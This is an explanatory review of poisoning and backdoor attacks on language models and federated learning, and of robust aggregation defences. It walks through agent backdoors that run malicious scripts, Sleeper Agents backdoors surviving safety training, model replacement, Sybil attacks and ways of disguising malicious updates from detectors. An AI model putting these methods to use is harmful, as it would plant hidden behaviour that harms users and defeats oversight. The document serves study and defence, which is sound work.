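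The exponent *a* determines how much a smaller share of poisoned data reduces the damage. If *a* is 2, as smooth theory predicts, cutting the share to a hundredth of its original size cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. If *a* is 1, the damage falls to a hundredth, and if *a* is ½, only to a tenth.

To explain exponents that aren't whole numbers, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The trainer caps the influence of such examples. A high cap preserves more of the information but also gives poison more influence, so the trainer chooses the cap that balances the two. If *q* measures how quickly extreme examples become rare, the damage with the best cap grows as

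- *p*^(*q*/(*q* + 2)) when each feature of the data has only a few examples, and
- *p*^(2 − 2/*q*) when each feature has plenty.

For *q* = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1. When examples are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate a feature because there is little clean data to outweigh it. With plenty of examples, every feature also has clean data, so the poison has less effect on each.

This helps reconcile the two measures. A trigger that never appears in clean text resembles a feature with no clean examples, so a large dataset can dilute the general damage but leave the backdoor intact. The comparison is only an analogy, because the exact results apply to the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis that needs further work.

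### What survives clean post-training

Ordinary users usually get a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and perhaps reinforcement learning. A backdoor that makes the base model write gibberish after a trigger is therefore little threat to them unless it survives this clean training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and tested whether the effects survived later training. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but those that make it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and all trained on the same number of tokens, whereas developers normally train larger models on more data.

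*Sleeper Agents*, published in the same year by Hubinger and colleagues, is an influential demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted particularly well in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But the researchers controlled the fine-tuning and added the backdoors after pretraining, so the experiment did not show how much poisoned web data would be needed to create one.

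Souly and colleagues didn't post-train their 72 pretrained models, but they did train models with language-switching backdoors to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30 per cent. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues state that they haven't shown that backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor.

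One explanation for the mixed results is that clean training removes a backdoor when it teaches the model to do nearly the opposite of what the backdoor does. For example, training a model to answer German questions in English counteracts a backdoor that makes it switch to German, and safety training counteracts one that makes it comply with harmful requests. Ordinary post-training contains nothing about producing gibberish after a strange phrase, so it may not remove that behaviour. This explanation fits the results for Pythia and those of Zhang and colleagues, though neither experiment tested it directly. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that model size also matters.

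#### An agent trained from start to finish

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through a whole training pipeline. The backdoor makes an agent download and run a malicious script. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

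The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing a trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one answer contained the malicious command. They argue that this measure is reasonable because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives averages over three training runs.

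| Trigger | Parameters | Success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing the company's name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path containing the company's name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path containing the company's name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Odd string of characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Odd string of characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
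| Odd string of characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The poison clearly caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the command, and the finished poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of answers when the request did not include the odd string. The figures in the table come from the more effective of two designs for the poisoned documents. With the other design, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in 32 attempts were only 3.2 per cent for the file path and 0.0 per cent for the odd string.

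The successes must have been concentrated on a minority of requests. If every attempt with the odd string had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of requests would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 per cent did. Repeating the same request would therefore help the attacker less than the average success rate suggests.

Post-training made the backdoor more effective. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, average success in 32 attempts was 30.2 per cent after pretraining, with single runs ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent. The average rose to 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, which also enabled it to carry out the attack. A developer who tested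 only the base model could have underestimated the danger.

The requests differed between the two triggers, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent. Requests with the file path asked the agent to set something up, and the published example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the odd string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything.

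### Whether 250 documents would be enough elsewhere

At a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent, Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. They also ran smaller tests, each with a single training run. Five of these tests used 250 poisoned documents and together covered both triggers and all three model sizes. In all five, the success rate in 32 attempts was 0.0 per cent, even before preference training and reinforcement learning.

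The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. A set of 250 therefore held about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. The runs with 2,500 agent documents are closer in the amount of text, but the attack worked little better in them. The next table shows success in 32 attempts with the odd string, after all the post-training.

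| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The 1.4 per cent corresponds to one success in about 1,400 attempts. That could still matter for an agent with many users, but the attack is far from reliable. The results for 50,000 documents don't vary consistently with the count, the share or the size of the model, and because each comes from a single run, they may mostly reflect chance. For comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model with the full 500,000 documents reached 20.0 per cent.

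When the trigger was the file path, 2,500 poisoned documents produced no successful attacks on the two smaller finished models. Hu and colleagues tested the largest model with this trigger only at 250 documents, where the attack failed, and at about 500,000, where it nearly always worked, so the number needed for that model could lie anywhere in between.

These results and the higher threshold that Pallakonda and colleagues found are evidence against applying the figure of 250 to complicated behaviour. But they don't show that the required number of poisoned documents grows with the dataset. An agent backdoor might need tens of thousands of documents and still need no more when the clean data doubles.

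Applying the figure to frontier models means extrapolating to larger models and more data. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to about 23 times as many tokens. Model size and data also grew together in their main experiment. They cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were easier to poison, so the larger models' greater susceptibility may have offset some of the dilution by clean data. A fairly small model trained on a very large dataset would lack that offset. For a given model size, the main experiment varied the amount of pretraining data only by a factor of four. The fine-tuning results suggest that dilution is weak over a wider range of data amounts, but they come from a different stage of training.

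Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size when the poisoned share of the data was fixed. But they tested only three sizes, all small by current standards, and the file path's success rate at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent between runs. Frontier developers' post-training is presumably also longer and more varied, so it is more likely to include examples that contradict a backdoor.

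Their pipeline had no midtraining either, and they note that its effect on poison is unknown. The 100 billion tokens of selected text used to midtrain Olmo 3 might weaken a backdoor, as continued clean training did for Pythia. But if the selected text includes a poisoned page, the model could be trained on that page again, closer to the end of training.

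## Why aggregation gives attackers a different way in

The attackers in the last two sections supplied text, images or labels, and the developer's software turned these into changes to the parameters. In federated learning, the clients compute those changes themselves, so a malicious client can send the server any numbers.

### The averaging formula

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard aggregation rule, federated averaging. In each round, every selected client *k* trains the current parameters θ on its own *n*ₖ examples and returns an update *u*ₖ. The server then computes

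new θ = θ + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *u*ₖ,

where *n* is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much.

Suppose ten letting agencies with the same number of records use this rule to train the rent model. The parameter *w* starts at 2, and 3 fits every agency's records best. Each agency trains its own copy of *w* until it reaches 3, then sends an update of +1. The average is +1, so the shared *w* becomes 3.

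### The argument in six premises

The argument that this arrangement gives attackers something extra has six premises:

1. The server receives updates and never sees the data behind them.
2. An average sets no limit on how far one client can move the result.
3. Honest clients' updates differ, so a malicious update can pass for an unusual honest one.
4. Clients receive the current model whenever the server selects them, so an attacker can see what earlier updates did and adjust the next one.
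5. Secure aggregation, where the server uses it, hides the individual updates as well.
6. One attacker may be able to join as many clients.

If all of these conditions hold, a client can change the model in ways that a supplier of data can't, and with less risk of detection. Many federated systems satisfy only some of them. For example, ten hospitals that have signed a contract know who the other members are and may see no need for secure aggregation.

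### One client can decide the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the premise about averages for a whole family of rules. They considered any rule that multiplies each client's update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results:

*F* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ, where *n* is now the number of clients.

Suppose the last client is a Byzantine client, meaning one that may send anything at all, and wants *F* to equal some vector *U*. It sends

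*u*ₙ = (*U* − λ₁*u*₁ − … − λₙ₋₁*u*ₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest updates cancel and *F* = *U*. So no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine client.

In the rent example, every weight is 1/10. Nine agencies send +1, and the tenth, the attacker, wants an average of −5. It sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, and the average is (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. The parameter *w* drops from 2 to −3, and the model prices a flat with 3 rooms at minus 900 euros a month. Adding honest agencies forces the attacker to send a more extreme number but doesn't stop the attack. With 999 honest agencies, it would have to send −5,999.

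Weighting by dataset size can make the attack easier. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a malicious client could report a larger dataset than it has. If the nine honest agencies report 100 records each and the tenth claims 9,100, the tenth gets 91 per cent of the weight. It then needs an update of about −5.6, instead of −59, to get the same result.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's updates, since the formula for *u*ₙ contains them. An ordinary client doesn't see these updates, but it can estimate their total from the models it receives, using a method that Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues describe in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022). The attacker compares the last two versions of the shared model to work out the sum of the last round's updates, then subtracts its own. It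 assumes that the honest clients will send roughly the same total in the next round.

This assumption fails if honest updates change a lot between rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack steers the shared model to any target if the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minima above the lowest point), the learning rate is small enough and the system doesn't bound each client's influence. They also tested it on handwritten digits, with one attacker against ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker made the shared model classify each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2 and so on.

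### Model replacement

An attacker who makes the model useless will probably be noticed soon. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, wanted a model that still does its job but contains a backdoor. Their method, model replacement, relies on the fact that honest updates largely cancel out once training is nearly finished. The attacker can then ignore the others' updates and proceed as follows:

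1. Start from the current parameters θ and train a model *X* that has the backdoor and performs well otherwise.
2. Multiply the difference by a factor γ that undoes the averaging, and send γ(*X* − θ).

With ten equally weighted clients, γ is 10. Suppose the agencies' model has reached *w* = 3 and has a second parameter, *v*, which applies only to advertisements with the odd phrase. The attacker wants *v* to be −6, so it sends a change of 0 for *w* and −60 for *v*. The honest agencies have never seen the phrase and send 0 for both. After one round, the shared model has *w* = 3 and *v* = −6, which is the same backdoor that the poisoned advertisements produced earlier.

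An attacker who doesn't know the right factor γ can raise it gradually and test each new version of the shared model for the backdoor. In the experiments, the exact factor was 100, but smaller factors also gave good results.

#### What the experiments found

For image classification, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, and the server selected 10 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. One malicious client taking part in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing the model's accuracy on its normal task. The measurement is fairly narrow because all the test pictures were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. It also helped the attacker that no other client had training pictures of the chosen cars.

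In the word-prediction experiment, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom were selected each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single malicious update again worked immediately. The attacker could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with a success rate of at least 90 per cent.

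Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with data poisoning, in which clients poison their data but otherwise follow the rules. A single client poisoning its data in a single round had no effect. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1 per cent of the clients in the image task worked as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent. For word prediction, model replacement achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the clients, or about 8 people. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning needs to reach the same success rate, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000, in the results section.

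### After the attacker stops taking part

The server may select a malicious client only once, so it matters how long a backdoor lasts under honest training. In the single-round experiments, the backdoor's success rate gradually fell after the attack. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last much longer.

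How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its trigger. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars look more like other clients' pictures. In the word predictor, 94 per cent of the weights belonged to individual words, and a client changed only the weights of words in its own data. A backdoor triggered by rare words therefore stayed mostly intact, as *v* does in the rent model as long as no honest agency uses the odd phrase.

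Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) applied this principle in *Neurotoxin*, an attack that restricts the backdoor to parameters that change little during training. Across ten language and image tasks, they found that this could make the best existing backdoors last twice as long.

Later attacks reportedly last longer. The attack in *SPA* (2025) used three malicious clients during 100 rounds of training. With no defence in place, its success rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than 900 rounds afterwards, while most of the older attacks faded rapidly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds on CIFAR-10. Its backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 rounds, even though the server used a defence called FLAME. Both papers present their own attacks, so their comparisons with older attacks may somewhat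 favour the new ones.

Many of the older backdoors faded, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies federated surveillance systems, is therefore too strong as a general rule when it concludes that honest aggregation alone can't remove an embedded backdoor. An operator can't count on a backdoor fading, though, and has no obvious way to know how many clean rounds would be enough.

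### How a malicious update stays hidden

An update of −60 among zeros is easy to spot if the server can inspect updates individually. The simplest form of model replacement therefore depends on a server that does not or cannot inspect them this way.

Looking helps less when honest clients have very different data. McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging for phones on the assumption that no user's data would be representative of everyone's. A hospital that treats mostly children will send unusual updates, and a server that discards them makes the model worse for children. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this tolerance by training the attacker's model on two aims at once:

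loss = α × (error on the normal task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the update looks).

The second term can represent any detector that the attacker knows about. A smaller α makes the update less conspicuous but may weaken the backdoor. If the detector checks only the size of an update, the attacker can train the backdoor normally and then scale the update up to just below the limit.

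*A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that a few clients could defeat the defences of its time by making small changes to many parameters. The malicious clients estimate the average honest update and how much honest updates vary, then shift every parameter by a chosen multiple of that variation. If honest updates to one parameter average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a malicious update of 0.5 doesn't stand out, because it is only one standard deviation below the average. Shifts this small across millions of parameters can add up to a large change in the model. Unlike Blanchard and colleagues' attacker, this one doesn't need to see the other clients' data or updates.

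#### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal private information, such as which words someone has typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposes a way for it to learn that sum without learning who sent what.

The method adds random numbers, called masks, that cancel out. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that each pair of clients agrees on two masks that add up to zero. Suppose agencies A and B each want to send 1 and agency C wants to send −59. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so −59 becomes 941.

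| Agency | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +370 (with B), +120 (with C) | 491 |
| B | 1 | −370 (with A), +250 (with C) | 881 |
| C | 941 | −120 (with A), −250 (with B) | 571 |

The three numbers add up to 1,943, which wraps around to 943, or −57, the correct sum of 1, 1 and −59. The server can see that the total is strange, but it can't tell from 491, 881 and 571 that agency C is responsible.

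The protocol protects honest clients' privacy even when an attacker controls up to a third of the devices, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum is useful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect a malicious update nor trace it to its sender. A later protocol could check each hidden update, though they describe doing this securely and efficiently as a difficult open problem.

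The server may also see more than a single overall total. In the Google system described by *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), secure aggregation is optional, and the resources it requires limit it to groups of at most hundreds of users. In larger rounds, the server adds up the totals of several groups without secure aggregation. An operator could therefore notice that one group's total is unusual, but couldn't tell which member was responsible.

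### Capping the size of updates

An obvious way around Blanchard and colleagues' result is to cap the size of each update. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit *S* to length *S*. This rule isn't linear, so the proof no longer applies. If *S* is 1, the attacking agency's update is clipped to −1, the average is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, and *w* rises to 2.8 instead of falling to −3.

Clipping prevents an attacker from ruining a model with one message. Farhadkhani and colleagues' digit attack failed when they switched to a version of the system that limits each user's influence on the shared model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over several rounds.

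Small updates can still add up when no other updates counteract them. With a limit of 1, the attacking agency can move *v* by only −0.1 per round, but the honest agencies don't change *v*, so it reaches −6 after 60 rounds. If the server selects the attacker in one round out of a hundred, the same attack takes 6,000 rounds. The honest agencies do correct the error in *w* as it grows.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping together with random noise on the word predictor, with 1,000 clients per round. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of the clients in a round, though much better for some trigger sentences than for others. In one test, five of the ten sentences needed updates above the clipping limit. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Clipping also works less well with secure aggregation,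 because the server can't see individual updates to check their length.

#### Multiplied identities

A cap applies to each client, so an attacker can get around it by running more clients. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one person takes part under many identities. If the attacker registers nine more agencies, each sending −1, the average becomes (9 − 10) / 19, or about −0.05, and the model stops improving even though every update respects the cap.

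How hard it is to create a fake identity depends on the system. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, which suggests that accounts on an open platform are easy to create. Inventing a hospital is much harder. Privacy measures can make duplicates harder to find. McMahan and colleagues note that the server doesn't need to know where an update came from, so clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. The strength of the argument depends heavily on a separate question, which is how many clients an attacker could realistically control in a large deployment.

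### A web corpus also pools strangers' contributions

Someone might object that none of this is special to federated learning. Developers of language models train on text from millions of strangers, and centralised training also averages the gradients in each batch. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, without access to the model's parameters.

As the objection says, pooling contributions is enough to let attackers in. But federated learning differs from training on web documents in who computes the gradient. The developer computes it for a web document, and can first read the document, remove duplicates or drop the whole site. A federated client directly chooses the change to the parameters and, unlike a web author, may get another chance after seeing the result.

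### Whether poisoned data could do as much

Farhadkhani and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, because they prove that in some settings a malicious update can achieve nothing that poisoned data couldn't. Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user has a model of their own and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. The system minimises

Σ (loss of each user's model on that user's data) + Σ (penalty for its distance from the shared model).

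By the theorem, an attacker whose updates converge to a fixed value can steer the shared model to a given target model if and only if some poisoned dataset would bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a guarantee that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the model they prefer. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions.

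The proof converts an attack that sends malicious updates into one that uses made-up data. If the malicious updates settle at a fixed value, some fixed personal model would produce nearly the same value. The attacker makes up examples and labels them with that model. Given enough examples, the guarantee ensures that the system learns this model as the attacker's personal model, which then pulls the shared model to the same place as the malicious updates would.

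In the agencies' simpler system, the attacker could follow the rules and train on one false record instead of inventing the update −59. A flat with 3 rooms and a rent of −171, or minus 17,100 euros, would move its copy of *w* from 2 to −57, so the correctly calculated update would be −59. But if the software rejects negative rents, the most harmful rent is 0, which gives an update of −2 and a shared *w* of 2.7. False data can therefore match an invented update only to the extent that the attacker is free to choose the data.

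Farhadkhani and colleagues' own attacks have this problem. The researchers show that one false data point is enough in linear regression, but with many users, that point becomes so extreme that a basic check could catch it. The attacker can split it into many ordinary-looking points, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. In the digit experiment, 2,000 poisoned images overcame 60,000 honest ones, but their pixel values lay outside the normal range. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed considerably more images.

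#### Neural networks and attackers who react

The theorem doesn't cover whole neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, but it can apply to the last layer if the others are frozen. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whole networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They chose a malicious gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, while a network has far more parameters, so images can't produce many of the possible gradients. The poisoned images were less effective overall than malicious gradients, but they could still reduce a network to random guessing, in some cases with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

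The attacker in these experiments saw the model's parameters at every step and made new images each time, which a web author can't do. Bouaziz and colleagues allowed this so they could compare data with gradients on equal terms. Their result suggests that much of a federated attacker's advantage comes from seeing the model and responding to it.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a gap between the two attacks even for convex losses. They studied how much a trained model can change when one honest example changes, which limits how well the model's performance carries over to new data. With *f* malicious clients out of *n*, and an aggregation rule designed to tolerate them, the extra sensitivity grows in proportion to

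- *f* / (*n* − *f*) if the malicious clients only poison their data, and
- at least √(*f* / (*n* − 2*f*)) if they can send anything and make up at least a third of the clients.

For 100 clients, raising *f* from 40 to 49 increases the first expression from 0.67 to 0.96 and the second from 1.4 to 4.9. The two differ because Byzantine clients can watch the training and switch behaviour when they notice a small change in the honest updates, while data poisoners have to commit to a dataset beforehand. The equivalence theorem doesn't contradict this, since it covers only attacks that converge. The proven gap has limited practical importance, however, because few attackers will control a third of the clients.

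### Volunteers' machines, ratings and merged models

Bouaziz and colleagues treat data points, machines and user accounts all as sources of influence on the gradient. The general label this suggests, "aggregation-based systems", is useful for some of the systems below but misleading for others.

| System | What a contributor sends | Can one contribution be arbitrarily large? | Does the contributor see the current model? | What can the operator inspect? |
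|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | An update | Yes, unless the server caps it | Yes | Updates at most, or only their sum |
| Web corpus | Documents | No | Usually not | The documents |
| Training on volunteers' machines | A gradient or update | Yes, unless the server caps it | Yes | Updates, and the data if the operator assigned it |
| Pool of human ratings | A choice between answers | No | Only its answers | The ratings |
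| Merged models | A complete set of parameters | Yes, unless the person merging caps it | Not before the merge | Each model |

**Training on volunteers' machines** comes closest to federated learning. Volunteers lend computing power and send back gradients or updates, so the result about linear rules applies unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that some crowd-sourced projects accept anyone who runs the software, even a modified version. But the purpose is to share work rather than protect private data, so the organiser can hand out the data and recompute a sample of the answers. Checking every answer would defeat the purpose of distributing the work, as Blanchard and colleagues observe about giving all machines the same work. Random checks take less computation, but they can miss a volunteer who cheats only once.

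**Pools of human ratings** fit the label poorly. Preference poisoning is better understood as data poisoning in which each rating has limited influence, because a rater only chooses the better of two answers and no choice can count as −59. The developer also computes the gradient and can read every rating. The similarities are that honest raters disagree, which gives a dishonest one some cover, and that one person may control many accounts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied raters who prefer the harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a secret word, so that the word later triggers harmful behaviour in general. They found this backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier backdoors in language models.

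**Model merging** means combining the parameters of separately trained models, often by averaging them. It works best when the models started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones. People often merge fine-tuned versions of one public model, which gives an attacker a known starting point.

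Model replacement then works almost unchanged. Suppose an attacker expects two versions of the rent model to be merged equally and wants *v* to end at −6. The attacker publishes a version with *v* at −12. The attacker has to guess the other model and the merge weights, and has only one round. The person merging the models also has the complete malicious model and can test it before using it, though ordinary tests would still miss the backdoor.

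## Aggregation rules designed to tolerate malicious clients

If a server averages clients' updates, or combines them with any other fixed weights, a single client can control the result. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few Byzantine clients, meaning clients that may send arbitrary updates. Most such rules rely on what the majority of updates have in common, so they work well only when honest clients send similar updates.

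### What tolerating Byzantine clients means

Attackers cannot manipulate a server that ignores every update, but such a server learns nothing, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) observe in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. A useful definition of robustness therefore has to compare a rule's output with the average of the honest updates.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) give one in *Fixing by Mixing*. Suppose at most *f* of *n* clients are Byzantine and the server doesn't know which. An aggregation rule *F* tolerates them with coefficient κ if, for every set of updates and every group *S* of *n* − *f* clients,

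‖*F* − mean of *S*‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the updates in *S* from that mean).

The condition must hold for every group because any of them could be the honest one. The right-hand side measures how much the group's members disagree. If they all send the same update, that side is zero, and the rule must return exactly that update.

No aggregation rule can work once half the clients are malicious. Suppose the clients are ten letting agencies, of which five send +1 and five send −1. The rule must return +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can satisfy both requirements.

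Some error is unavoidable even with fewer attackers. Suppose up to two of seven agencies may be Byzantine, and five send 0 while two send 1. The two may be the attackers, in which case every honest update is 0, so the rule must return 0. But the two may also be honest, with the attackers among the five. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and an average squared distance from the mean of 0.24. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.16, so κ can't be below 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3. *Fixing by Mixing* gives a general lower limit on κ of *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) for any *f* below *n*/2, which is also 2/3 here.

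### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

One set of updates is enough to compare the first three rules. Five honest agencies send 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for the parameter *w*, an average of 1. Two malicious agencies send −4 and −29. The average of all seven is −4, so federated averaging would move *w* far in the wrong direction.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately. In order, the updates are −29, −4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the median is 0.9. Replacing −29 with −1,000,000 would not change the median.

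The **trimmed mean** removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If the server removes two values from each end, it keeps 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, which average 0.83. The result is a little low because both attackers' values are at the bottom, so the two values removed from the top are honest.

Yin and colleagues analysed both rules for clients whose data comes from the same source. With *N* examples per client and a share α of Byzantine clients, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

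α/√*N* + 1/√(*Nn*).

The first term is the error caused by Byzantine clients, and the second is the ordinary uncertainty from limited data. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The median has an extra 1/*N* term, which matters when there are many clients with few examples each.

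These formulas leave out the number of parameters, *d*. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both rules can be √*d* times the best achievable, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters. *Fixing by Mixing* finds no such dependence on *d*. The two results are compatible because they measure disagreement among honest clients differently. The 2022 paper uses the spread in the single most variable direction, whereas *Fixing by Mixing* adds up the spread over all parameters, which tends to grow with *d*.

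**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about linear rules, chooses one client's whole update:

1. For each update, find the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. This is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

With seven agencies and *f* = 2, each update's score uses its three nearest neighbours. The closest updates to 1.1 are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3, so 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. This is the lowest score, so Krum returns 1.1. The malicious updates score about 70 and 2,389.

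A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, but two attackers working together can defeat it. In the example, this rule picks −4 because −4 is exactly the average of the seven updates, and the average minimizes that total. The agency that sent −29 had no chance of being chosen, but its update moved the average to its partner's −4. Krum avoids this by leaving distant updates out of each score.

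Krum's guarantee requires that 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* of the *n* clients are Byzantine, and that honest updates stay close to the true gradient. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with 100 clients and 10 Byzantine ones, the typical distance between an honest update and the gradient must be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce this distance by using more examples per step, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, which makes the condition harder to meet. Krum also compares every pair of updates, so its computation time grows with the square of the number of clients, while the median's grows linearly.

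### Geometric median, centred clipping and FLTrust

The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because it uses plain distances instead of squared ones, a remote update can't move it far. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median, 0.9 in the example. With several parameters, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so no update has any effect, while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approximates it in several passes over the updates.

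**Centred clipping** comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), by Karimireddy and colleagues. The clipping in the previous section limited how far an update could be from zero. This version limits how far it can be from a running estimate *c* of the honest average:

result = *c* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *c*) × min(1, τ / ‖*u*ᵢ − *c*‖).

Suppose the estimate from earlier rounds is 1 and the limit τ is 0.5. The five honest updates are all within 0.5 of the estimate, so they keep their full effect. Each attacker counts as only 0.5 below the estimate, and the result is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The researchers combine this with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. This averaging reduces the honest clients' noise, so an attacker who pushes slightly in the same direction every round can do less damage. In their tests, the rule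 reached good accuracy with limits from 0.1 to 1,000.

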